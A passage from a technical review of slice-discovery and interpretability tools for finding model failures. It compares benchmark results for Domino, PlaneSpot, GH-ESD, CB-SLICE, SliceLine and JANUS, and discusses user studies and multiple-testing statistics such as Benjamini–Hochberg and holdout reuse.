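Barlow finds failures with a decision tree. Even PlaneSpot, the team's own tool, missed about half the planted slices in photographs under the looser criteria. Its lead over Domino there is uncertain because both figures have a standard error of five percentage points. Spotlight dropped from second place to third, partly because Domino's CLIP embeddings suit photographs better than drawn shapes. The team couldn't calculate a false discovery rate for the photographs because a group that matched no planted slice might still be a natural failure.

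Domino's 38% looks like a confirmation of its earlier 36%, but the two benchmarks use different criteria, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

### More failures and narrower ones

In SpotCheck, every tool's discovery rate fell as the number of planted failures rose from one to three. All except Spotlight also did worse on more specific slices, which depended on more features and contained fewer images.

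These trends were harder to test on photographs because a model doesn't always learn the failures that researchers try to plant. Of the 90 models in the main experiment, only 65 learned every planted failure. Models with more planted failures were also less likely to learn the specific ones, which made the effects of number and specificity hard to separate. Plumb and colleagues therefore trained new models that held one factor fixed. They used 82 models with only broad failures to test the effect of number, and 70 models with a single failure to test specificity. Discovery rates generally fell as the number of failures rose, and all the tools did worse on specific failures.

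Plumb and colleagues say the benchmark behind Domino's original result may be too optimistic because it only tested models with a single planted failure. They also cite research in which fixing one failure often made a model worse on another, so a developer who finds and fixes only one of three failures could make the two hidden ones worse.

### GESD and the failures experts noticed

Zhang and colleagues instead collected real failures for a benchmark called GESD. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which traces the outlines of objects, on more than 12,000 photographs. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors and described 42 failure slices, half for detection and half for segmentation. In one slice, the detectors mistook red traffic signs for stop signs. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual errors to the descriptions.

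On the detection slices, the team's own tool, GH-ESD, reported 102 slices with a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.90. Precision is the share of reported slices that match a known one, and recall is the share of known slices that the tool reported. HiBug2 reported 3,666 slices with a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.71. GH-ESD therefore found 19 of the 21 known slices along with about 27 irrelevant ones, while HiBug2 found 15 along with more than 2,300 irrelevant ones. A developer could read all of GH-ESD's output in an afternoon, but would probably stop long before the end of HiBug2's.

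A recall of 0.90 is far better than anything the older tools managed on photographs. But several features of the benchmark make it easier than ordinary use:

- The team replaced every error outside the known slices with the correct answer. In ordinary data, a tool also has to deal with errors that fit no pattern.
- The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each reported slice meant the same as a known one. GH-ESD used the same language model to write its hypotheses, which could favour its wording.
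- The known slices are the ones that three experts noticed in the errors. A failure that they overlooked can't lower anyone's recall.

Another result suggests that many of the benchmark's failures were fairly easy to guess. Using only hypotheses from a language model's general knowledge, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.62, compared with 0.73 for the full tool and 0.21 using only hypotheses drawn from the images. General knowledge will suggest that a detector may struggle with a bicycle behind a person, but it is less likely to suggest a fault that affects one hospital's scanner.

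Zhang and colleagues also warn that recall is sensitive to the rule for matching slices. A tool may split one known slice into several or merge two into one, and rules differ in how they treat these cases. They therefore used precision at 10 as their main measure, on which HiBug2 scored 0.63, much closer to GH-ESD's 0.73. These scores understate the gap in usefulness, because precision at 10 doesn't count the thousands of irrelevant slices.

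### CB-SLICE's results

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE in 2026 on four datasets with known failure slices. In Waterbirds, the model distinguishes landbirds from waterbirds, and the failures are birds on the wrong background. In CelebA, it distinguishes men from women in celebrity portraits, and one of the failures is blond men. In MetaShift, the failures are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits. The team coloured 90% of the "1 + 1" images red and made "2 + 2" images rare, so the failures are uncoloured "1 + 1" images and all "2 + 2" images.

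These are the precision at 10 scores on concept bottleneck models whose two stages the team trained together:

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE did best on all four. It got a perfect score on MNIST-Sum, where the failures were the most extreme because the model got every image in both planted slices wrong. Spotlight's sharp drop from 79% on drawn shapes is surprising, and a good reason not to choose a tool based on one benchmark.

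The comparison somewhat favours CB-SLICE, which groups only the cases the model got wrong, whereas Domino groups correct and incorrect cases together. The team also had to adapt HiBug2 to use the datasets' own labels instead of tags from a GPT model. CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models, so these scores don't show how well a developer could use it to find failures in an ordinary network.

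### Two scores for Domino on Waterbirds

Domino has a precision at 10 of 1.00 on Waterbirds in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, but 0.53 on an ordinary network in the tests by Konforti and colleagues. The data are the obvious explanation for the gap. Researchers made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, about 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background, so the model learns to rely on the background. In the official validation and test sets, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

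Konforti and colleagues rebuilt the validation set with the same mixture of birds and backgrounds as the training set, so that they could search for failures in similar data. They write in the main text that they resampled it from the training images, but in the appendix that they used the official validation and test images. The appendix fits their counts better, because the training set kept its usual 4,795 images. The rebuilt set has 3,696 images, including only 155 landbirds on water and 44 waterbirds on land.

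This makes the task much harder. Picking ten landbirds at random would score about 0.5 on average in a balanced set, where about half of landbirds are on water, but only about 0.05 in the rebuilt set, where about 5% are. A score of 0.53 on the rebuilt set is therefore roughly ten times chance, while a perfect score on the balanced set is only twice chance.

The studies differed in more than their data. Zhang and colleagues copied the scores of competing tools from earlier papers and didn't rerun them. Konforti and colleagues trained their own network and let a standard clustering score choose the number of groups, which gave Domino four groups instead of its usual 25. When they switched networks but kept the same images, Domino's score fell from 0.53 to 0.42. On their two kinds of concept bottleneck model, it was 0.72 and 0.62. No experiment changed only the mixture of images, so its share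 of the gap is unknown.

The rarity of the failures probably explains much of the lower score, since Domino also did worst on rare slices in its creators' tests. The lower score is also more relevant to developers, because they can balance a dataset by background only if they already suspect that the background matters, and then they hardly need a search tool.

Simply sorting errors by class and drawing ten at random from each would give an average precision at 10 of about 0.44, not far below Domino's 0.53. This estimate uses the accuracies and counts that Konforti and colleagues give, which imply that the ordinary network misclassified about 42 landbirds, 26 of them on water, and about 41 waterbirds, 11 of them on land.

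Domino's groups were also much less pure than their top ten images suggest. On average, the true slice made up only 5% of the matching group. This is partly because Domino used four groups, which average 924 images each. Even if a group of that size contained all 155 landbirds on water, they would make up only 17% of it.

Waterbirds may be too easy in its balanced form. Zhang and colleagues also tested Domino on NICO++, a set of photographs with 30 failure slices instead of two, where it scored between 0.24 and 0.27.

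### How planted failures differ from natural ones

Discovery rates for planted failures apply to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Plumb and colleagues call this an open question, and there are reasons to think natural failures could be either easier or harder to find.

Planted failures are often more severe than natural ones. SpotCheck's models got almost everything in the planted slices wrong, but a natural failure can be a drop from 95% accuracy to 80%, which leaves far fewer errors to group together. Planted failures are also easy to describe, because researchers define them with labels already in the dataset, such as "zebra" or "eyeglasses". A natural failure may depend on something that nobody recorded and that the tool's embedding barely represents. Finally, researchers discard models that didn't learn the planted failure. In the COCO experiments, this left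 a larger share of broad slices, which are easier to find.

However, a model trained on real photographs also has failures that nobody planted. If a tool reports one of these instead of the planted slice, the benchmark counts a useful discovery as a miss. The model may also fail on only part of a planted slice. For example, its poor overall performance on zebras might come from only some of the zebra photos. A tool that isolates those photos has found the real problem but may not cover enough of the planted slice to get credit.

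The exact balance of these effects is unknown, but Domino did worse on trained models than on simulated ones, and all four tools that Plumb and colleagues tested did worse on photographs than on drawn shapes, even with looser criteria. A developer should therefore give more weight to the results on photographs and expect a small or mild failure to be harder to find than the averages suggest.

### What a clean report is worth

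The earlier example, in which a clean report lowered the chance of a hidden failure from 50% to 39%, is one case of a general formula. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has one important failure slice, and let d be the probability that the tool finds such a slice. If the tool never raises a false alarm, the probability of a hidden failure after a clean report is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

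With the same even starting odds but a discovery rate of 90% instead of Domino's 36%, the chance that the model has a failure when the tool finds none is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. The table gives this chance for several of the discovery rates above and for different starting probabilities.

| Discovery rate | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (Barlow, photographs) | 19% | 48% | 78% |
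| 36% (Domino, 2022 tests) | 14% | 39% | 72% |
| 48% (PlaneSpot, photographs) | 12% | 34% | 68% |
| 90% (GH-ESD, GESD) | 2% | 9% | 29% |

The probability that a model has a failure before it is tested matters as much as the tool. A developer may have good reason to suspect a failure, for example if most collapsed lungs in the training set have drains. When a tool that finds 90% of failures reports none in such a case, there is still a 29% chance of a hidden one.

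False alarms don't change these figures if they are equally likely whether or not the model has a hidden failure, because they then make clean reports rarer by the same proportion in both cases. However, a tool that returns thousands of slices will almost never give a literally clean report.

A tool that finds one failure may still have missed others. Suppose a model has two important failure slices and the tool has a 36% chance of finding each, independently of the other. It finds at least one of them 59% of the time, but in 78% of those cases it misses the other.

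The discovery rate d should be the rate for the kind of failure the developer is worried about, which can be far below the average. If a tool drops every group with fewer than ten images, its discovery rate for a slice of four images is zero, and a clean report doesn't change the probability that such a failure exists.

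## How people misread what a tool shows them

The discovery rates above assume that people interpret a tool's output correctly. If a developer misjudges what the images in a slice have in common, their hypothesis about where the model fails will be wrong. They may then spend months fixing a problem that doesn't exist while the real failure remains.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model really does worse on other images that fit a person's description of a slice. Most earlier papers didn't check this.

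### From twenty photographs to a hypothesis

Johnson and colleagues trained a model to recognise objects in COCO photographs. They wanted to study natural failures, so they planted none. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and took four slices per object from each tool. For comparison, they built the same number of slices by randomly choosing photographs in which the model had missed the object. This gave them 60 slices, 20 from each source.

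The 15 participants were computer science students with some machine learning experience. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, the screen showed the top 20 photographs, with red borders around the model's errors, and the model's accuracy on those 20 next to its overall accuracy. Participants described a group on which they thought the model did worse, marked the photographs that fit the description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. The study produced 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

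To test a hypothesis, the team used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they fit the description, then picked up to 40 that actually matched it. They found too few matching photographs to test 44 of the hypotheses, which left 136. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of photographs of the same object.

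| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

People formed correct hypotheses significantly more often with Domino than with random errors, and no other difference in correctness was statistically significant. With random errors, they were still correct about a third of the time, perhaps because people can guess many of the things that make an object hard to recognise, such as being small or partly hidden.

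PlaneSpot's slices looked as convincing as Domino's. About as many photographs fit the descriptions, and participants found the slices no harder to describe, but half of their hypotheses about these slices were wrong. How well the photographs fit the description was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fit, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two tools' slices. Some earlier papers had treated this kind of fit as evidence that a tool worked.

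People also described the same slice differently. All three readers gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For another 12 slices, they gave three different descriptions. Different descriptions can all be correct, but a developer working alone will usually think of only one.

The percentages depend on the comparison sample. The model recognised broccoli in 58% of all broccoli photographs, but in 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", probably because CLIP tends to rank clear views higher. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared each group with another sample selected using CLIP. When they used all photographs of the object instead, fewer hypotheses counted as correct, but their main findings held. They also note that people who know the subject well might interpret slices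 differently. For example, a radiologist might notice a missing chest drain that a student would overlook.

When people misinterpret what a tool finds, the tool is less useful than its discovery rate suggests. Domino recovered 38% of the planted failures in photographs. If people correctly described 73% of those, the developer would have a correct description of only about 28% of the planted failures. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different experiments.

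### Why a convincing slice can be wrong

Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. If a tool returns only the 10% that the model got wrong, the model appears to fail on every such photograph.

If a model classified 200 photographs of zebras with people and got 180 right and 20 wrong, a developer who saw only the 20 errors would see a consistent group with 0% accuracy. But the model's accuracy on all 200 photographs is 90%. If it is 85% accurate on zebras in general, it does slightly better when people are present.

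The mistake is to confuse two different proportions:

share of displayed photographs that fit the description = 20 / 20 = 100%

share of photographs fitting the description that the model gets wrong = 20 / 200 = 10%

The developer can see the first proportion on the screen, but the hypothesis is about the second, so a description can fit a slice well and still be wrong.

Johnson and colleagues attribute this to how the tools work. Searching for groups with many errors favors picking the errors out of a group and leaving out the correct predictions. Several participants wanted to see more than the 20 photographs, and one wanted to retrieve others to test a description. The team suggests that tools look for counterevidence, meaning cases that contradict the user's hypothesis. In the zebra example, seeing even a few of the 180 correctly classified photographs would make the developer doubt that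 the model always fails.

Some newer evaluations still rely on users' opinions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners to find error slices with HiBug2 and with an earlier version, then say which they preferred. The criteria included how consistent the slices looked and how useful they seemed for debugging, and the zebra slice could do well on both.

### Collecting every matching case

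The remedy is to collect all the cases that fit a description before judging how the model handles them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, a tool that does this for text.

Suppose a developer notices that a filter for toxic comments has flagged a few harmless comments about Muslims. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" would miss relevant comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. SemSlicer turns the developer's description into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every comment in the dataset. The developer can then compare the filter's accuracy on the matching comments with its overall accuracy. The same approach would collect all 200 zebra photographs and reveal the 90% accuracy.

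Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices from four text datasets that already had labels showing which texts belonged to each slice. The models did significantly worse than average on seven of the slices. SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other. Collecting one slice from 6,000 comments cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

A tool that collects the wrong texts for a slice can report a failure that doesn't exist. SemSlicer's sorting mistakes made a hate-speech classifier appear to do badly on texts about gay people. The classifier was right on 70.6% of those texts, slightly above its average of 69.4%, but on only 63.8% of the texts that SemSlicer collected for the slice. However, some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes were probably errors in the original labels. The team examined 40 comments that the tool seemed to have included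 wrongly and concluded that 24 did belong.

A description may also fail to express what the user means. One researcher asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "he" or "she". After seeing these results, the researcher realised they were really interested in power imbalances, and the team ran the search again.

GH-ESD, by Zhang and colleagues, has a similar safeguard. It tests each hypothesis on objects the model got right as well as those it got wrong. In one version of the test, the tool keeps a hypothesis only if errors and matching scores have a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5.

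Collecting every matching case helps expose false alarms, but it can't reveal a miss, because someone has to suggest the description first.

### Explanation tools and faults nobody suspects

Developers also look for a model's faults using explanation methods, which try to show why it made a prediction. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether these methods can expose a misleading correlation that the user doesn't already suspect.

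The researchers planted spurious correlations in the training data of models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. In one case, they put a hospital tag on every training X-ray of a child in the age group just before puberty. In others, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class linked to the signal, they considered the model faulty.

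The team tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Heat maps** highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the prediction.
- **Concept tests** measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as the wrist or a hospital tag.
- **Training-image rankings** list the training images that had the most influence on a prediction.

Heat maps could reveal the tag if the user looked at an X-ray that had one. Heat maps for the faulty bone-age model scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. But heat maps for a sound model, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so they could make a sound model look faulty too. All the heat-map methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

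Concept tests could detect reliance on the tag or the stripes only if the user thought to test for them. The results for ordinary medical concepts gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. Training-image rankings were similarly limited, because the user had to choose a test image with the suspicious feature.

Adebayo and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". The team warned some of them about possible misleading signals and didn't warn the others. These were the median ratings:

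| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who received a warning and saw concept tests clearly rejected the faulty model. However, explanations didn't make people more willing to deploy it. People who saw only predictions gave it a 4, while those who also saw explanations gave it a 3. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. People who saw training-image rankings were just as doubtful about the sound model.

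*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect unknown misleading correlations. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. Researchers can compare a faulty model's explanations with a sound model's and find a difference, but a developer usually has only one model, so they may miss even a real difference.

### High confidence with few faults found

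People can also feel confident that they understand a model while overlooking most of its faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant used one of two popular interpretability tools, which chart how features such as age and education affect the predictions.

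The task contained six common problems for them to notice. For example, the team had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the dataset, which created a suspicious spike in predicted income at that age.

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the team gave credit for any expression of confusion or suspicion. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

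The team then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they didn't rate the explanations as significantly less reasonable, and they were about as willing to deploy the model as the others. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model's readiness for deployment above neutral. People with more machine-learning experience tended to give lower ratings.

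The survey had no group without an interpretability tool, so it can't establish that the tools caused the overconfidence. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 119 practitioners that included such a group. One group worked in an ordinary programming notebook, and the other four each used a different interpretability tool. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on similar census data.

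The group without a tool answered 59% of the questions correctly, while the other groups answered 41% to 44% correctly. It also spent about 20 minutes on the questions on average, compared with three to five for the others. Its members were more likely to write their own code and read the documentation, so the extra effort may explain much of their better performance.

The people without a tool were also less confident, although the researchers didn't test whether this difference was statistically significant. Across all the groups, more confident people tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). This means a developer's confidence isn't good evidence that they have understood the model.

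### Whether clean reports reassure people too much

None of these experiments measured how confident people were in a model before and after they saw a clean report. The 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues measured trust in the interpretability tool, rather than the model, before and after use. The average score rose from 3.70 to 3.90, but 11 people were too few to tell whether the change was more than chance.

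The evidence that debugging tools create a false sense of security is indirect. Slice discovery methods miss many known failures, and people can be confident that they understand a model while overlooking its faults. It is reasonable to infer that a report that finds no failures would reassure some people too much, but these experiments did not observe this directly. Debugging tools may not always increase confidence, since people gave the faulty dog-breed model lower ratings after seeing explanations.

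To test directly how developers interpret a clean report, researchers could give them a model and ask them to estimate the chance that it has an important hidden failure. They could then show a random half of the developers a clean report, tell them how often the tool finds such failures, and ask everyone again. In the earlier example, a clean report from a tool with a 36% discovery rate should lower the estimate from 50% to 39%. If developers lowered it to 10% instead, the report would have reassured them far more than it should.

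## Patterns that arise by chance and real ones too weak to confirm

A developer can read a tool's output correctly and still be wrong about the model, because some patterns in any dataset arise by chance. A group of cases may contain many errors through bad luck alone, and a search for the worst group tends to pick one of these. Statistical checks can remove most of these false alarms, but on small datasets they also remove many real failures.

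### Why the worst of many groups looks bad

Suppose a model has the same 10% chance of getting each case wrong, so it has no failure slices. A tool divides 2,000 cases into 100 groups of 20. A typical group contains two errors, but the worst group contains about six on average, an error rate of 30%. A developer who saw only that group would think the model was three times as likely to fail there as elsewhere.

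If the developer collected 20 new cases of the same kind, the model would get about two wrong. The tool chose the group because it had many errors, so the developer can't also use those errors to estimate how often the model fails on such cases. Statisticians call reusing data this way circular analysis or "double dipping", and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) includes it.

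Error rates vary less between larger groups. With 200 cases in each of 100 groups, the worst group's error rate is about 16% on average. Chance patterns therefore tend to look more dramatic in small samples, and people can mistake a large effect for strong evidence. When Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated pairs of unrelated measurements, the correlations that passed a significance test by chance were roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 samples, but only 0.2 to 0.25 with 100.

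Selecting the slices with the highest measured error rates exaggerates real failures too. A slice with a true error rate of 20% is more likely to top the list in a dataset where its measured rate happens to be 35%, so that rate will usually fall when someone tests the slice again.

### Testing slices during the search

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a tool called Slice Finder that checks for chance patterns as it searches. It works on tables such as census records and defines slices by recorded features, for example married people with a doctorate. It starts with single features, adds more one at a time, and compares the model's loss inside and outside each slice:

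t = (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside / cases inside + variance outside / cases outside)

A large t means chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But a trivial gap can be statistically significant in a large dataset, so Slice Finder also requires a minimum effect size, which measures the gap relative to the spread of the losses.

Testing each slice at the usual 5% level allows too many false alarms. If the model has no failure slices, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁸), and a search may run thousands of tests. Slice Finder therefore uses α-investing, which starts with an allowance for false alarms. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each significant slice adds some back. The number of tests doesn't have to be set in advance, so a user can keep exploring.

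Slice Finder tests the simplest and largest slices first and risks its whole budget on each test, assuming that most real failures come early. A small slice tested late may therefore have little chance of passing. In most experiments, however, Chung and colleagues assumed that every slice was significant. Among the census slices they list, the one with the largest effect size, 1.07, contains five people.

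Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, left out significance tests. Their tool finds the feature combinations with the highest scores:

score = α · (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) · (all cases / cases in slice − 1)

The user sets α, here a weight between 0 and 1, to balance high error against large size. It must be above 0.5, or no slice can score above zero, even one that contains every error. By default, a slice must have at least 32 cases or 1% of the dataset, whichever is larger.

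Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because the tool returns only a few large slices, which people inspect using statistical tests. But requiring at least 32 cases per slice gives limited protection. In the example with random errors, the worst of 100 groups of 32 would still have an error rate of 25% on average. Inspecting slices without a test wouldn't help much either, because every slice has a tidy description, even when its errors are accidental.

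In *AutoSlicer*, Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C. (2022) criticise SliceLine for giving no measure of uncertainty. Their own tool tests each slice separately at the 1% significance level. On one census dataset, it tested 63,861 slices and reported 303. Chance alone could produce hundreds of significant slices in a search that large, so it is unclear how many of the 303 were real. A faster search tested fewer than half as many slices but reported 374. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness in the test itself.

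### Permutation tests and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction

A permutation test measures how easily chance could produce a pattern. Suppose a language model answers 20 questions and gets five wrong. Six of the questions are long, and the model gets four of those wrong. The error rate is 67% on long questions and 7% on the rest.

To test this pattern, a developer repeatedly shuffles the labels "long" and "short" among the questions, always keeping six long ones, and measures how often the gap is at least as large as the one observed. That proportion is the p-value. With only 20 questions, the developer can easily calculate it exactly. Of the 38,760 ways to choose six questions, 540 give a gap at least this large, so the p-value is 1.4%.

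That looks convincing for a single property, but if the developer tried ten such properties, all unrelated to the errors, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one looked this strong. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so ten tests at 5% would each require a p-value of 0.005 or lower. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but it misses more real patterns.

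The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported patterns that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank r at which

p(r) ≤ q · r / L

To limit false findings, a developer can rank patterns from the smallest p-value to the largest and give each a limit of its rank times q/L. Here L is the number of tests and q is the expected share of false patterns the developer will accept among those reported. The developer finds the last pattern whose p-value is within its limit and reports every pattern up to that rank. With ten properties and q at 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. Question length, with a p-value of 0.014, would fail if it were the only strong pattern, because the first limit is 0.01. If another property had a p-value of 0.018, both would pass, because 0.018 is below the second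 limit. The method is guaranteed to keep the expected share of false patterns within q only under certain conditions on how the tests depend on one another.

### Confirming a pattern on a holdout set

A more direct check is to count errors on a holdout set of labelled cases that were not used in the search. In the example with random errors, this would show that the unlucky group's high error rate was due to chance.

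This protection weakens if developers reuse the same holdout set and let the results guide them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave each case 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They picked attributes that correlated with the label in both the training set and the holdout set, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the same holdout set, even though that set contained 10,000 cases. A developer who tries many descriptions of a slice on one holdout set and reports the best one makes a similar mistake.

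As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues put a program between the analyst and the holdout set. If a result from the training set also holds on the holdout set, the program only confirms it. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. The analyst then learns too little about individual holdout cases to fit a pattern to them. In the noise experiment, this prevented the false result.

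### How JANUS checks proposed patterns

*Measurement Under Selection* introduces JANUS, a procedure that combines shuffling with a holdout set. JANUS checks a list of yes/no properties proposed by an auditor or another tool, such as whether a question is long, and doesn't search for slices itself.

1. The auditor splits the cases into a discovery set and a holdout set, and fixes the properties without looking at the errors in either.
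2. For each property, JANUS calculates the lift on the discovery set, which is the error rate on cases with the property minus the rate on cases without it.
3. It makes decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes/no labels among the cases. A decoy has no real connection to the errors, so its lift shows how large a gap chance can produce.
4. It compares the real properties with the decoys to choose a minimum size of lift, τ, and selects the properties that reach it.
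5. It recalculates the lift of each selected property on the holdout set. JANUS confirms the property only if both groups have enough cases, the gap has the same direction as before, and it is at least ten percentage points.

To choose τ, JANUS estimates what share of the selected properties would be false:

estimated false discovery proportion = (L / K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

L is the number of real properties and K is the number of decoys. R(τ) is the number of real properties with a lift of at least τ in either direction, and D(τ) is the same count for decoys. JANUS uses the smallest τ that keeps the estimate at or below 10%.

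For example, suppose there are ten properties and 200 decoys. If 12 decoys (6%) reach τ, we would expect about 0.6 of the ten properties to reach it by chance. If six properties reach it, the estimated share due to chance is 0.6 / 6, or 10%, and all six go on to the holdout check.

### What JANUS confirmed

The paper's controlled audit used 160 questions with a known source of difficulty. Each question asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Some projects led directly to their code, while for others the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code.

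The model got 65% of the questions with these long chains wrong, but only 7.5% of the others. In several errors it gave a vendor or subsidiary code instead of completing the chain. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties on its list. Five of the six involved long chains, so they were overlapping descriptions of one weakness. The sixth was a lower error rate when the necessary rows came late in the tables. Even the very large, real effect of long chains shrank, from a lift of 67 percentage points on the discovery set to 48 on the holdout set.

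The team then audited samples from two public benchmarks, where nobody knew the true failure slices. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents. The model got 66 of 150 questions wrong on MuSiQue and 59 of 115 on LongBench v2. SliceLine found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. JANUS tested seven properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and confirmed none of them.

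This doesn't prove that SliceLine's groups arose by chance. The group with 93% errors combined three properties, and JANUS did not test that combination. But in a separate analysis of one split of the LongBench v2 data, 20 of 34 properties had a lift of at least ten points in either direction, and only one of the 20 passed an individual permutation test at the 5% level. None passed the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The one that passed the individual test, a high density of names and similar phrases, went with an error rate 36 points lower on the discovery set, but the gap shrank to five points on the holdout set.

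### JANUS and Benjamini–Hochberg compared

Benjamini–Hochberg with q at 10% selected the same six properties in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks. To compare the two methods' false alarms, the team shuffled the models' errors 50,000 times, so any pattern that either method confirmed had arisen by chance. Both methods used the same holdout check.

| Audit | False pattern confirmed by JANUS | False pattern confirmed by Benjamini–Hochberg |
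|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2, where it had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. If the strongest property has a higher lift than every decoy, the estimated false discovery proportion is zero and the property passes the first stage. Even if all 141 lifts came from chance, one of the 41 properties could rank first about 29% of the time. In a paired test, raising the number of decoys to 1,000 cut the rate of false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7%. These results give little reason to prefer JANUS to the standard correction when an auditor has a fixed list of properties.

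### Real failures that go unconfirmed

The team also simulated audits in which one property really raised the error rate from 40% to a higher level. Half the cases had the property, and the numbers of cases, properties and decoys matched the three real audits.

| Audit | Cases | 10-point difference confirmed | 15-point difference confirmed | Difference confirmed about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
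| Controlled | 160 | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

A model that fails on 50% of one kind of question and 40% of the rest would almost always get a clean report, because the samples are too small to measure that ten-point gap. In the controlled audit, the holdout set has 80 cases, about 40 of them of that kind. The standard error of the measured difference is then about 11 points, which is more than the true difference, so chance can easily erase or reverse the gap.

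JANUS would confirm such a gap only 3.3% of the time, so a clean report would lower the chance of a hidden failure only from 50% to 49%.

More cases help, but only with differences above the ten-point minimum. A true 10-point difference passes the holdout check about half the time even in a very large sample, and a 5-point difference almost never does. For larger differences, *Measurement Under Selection* gives an approximate size for the holdout set:

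n ≥ z² / (δ − c)² · [(p₀ + δ)(1 − p₀ − δ) / π + p₀(1 − p₀) / (1 − π)]

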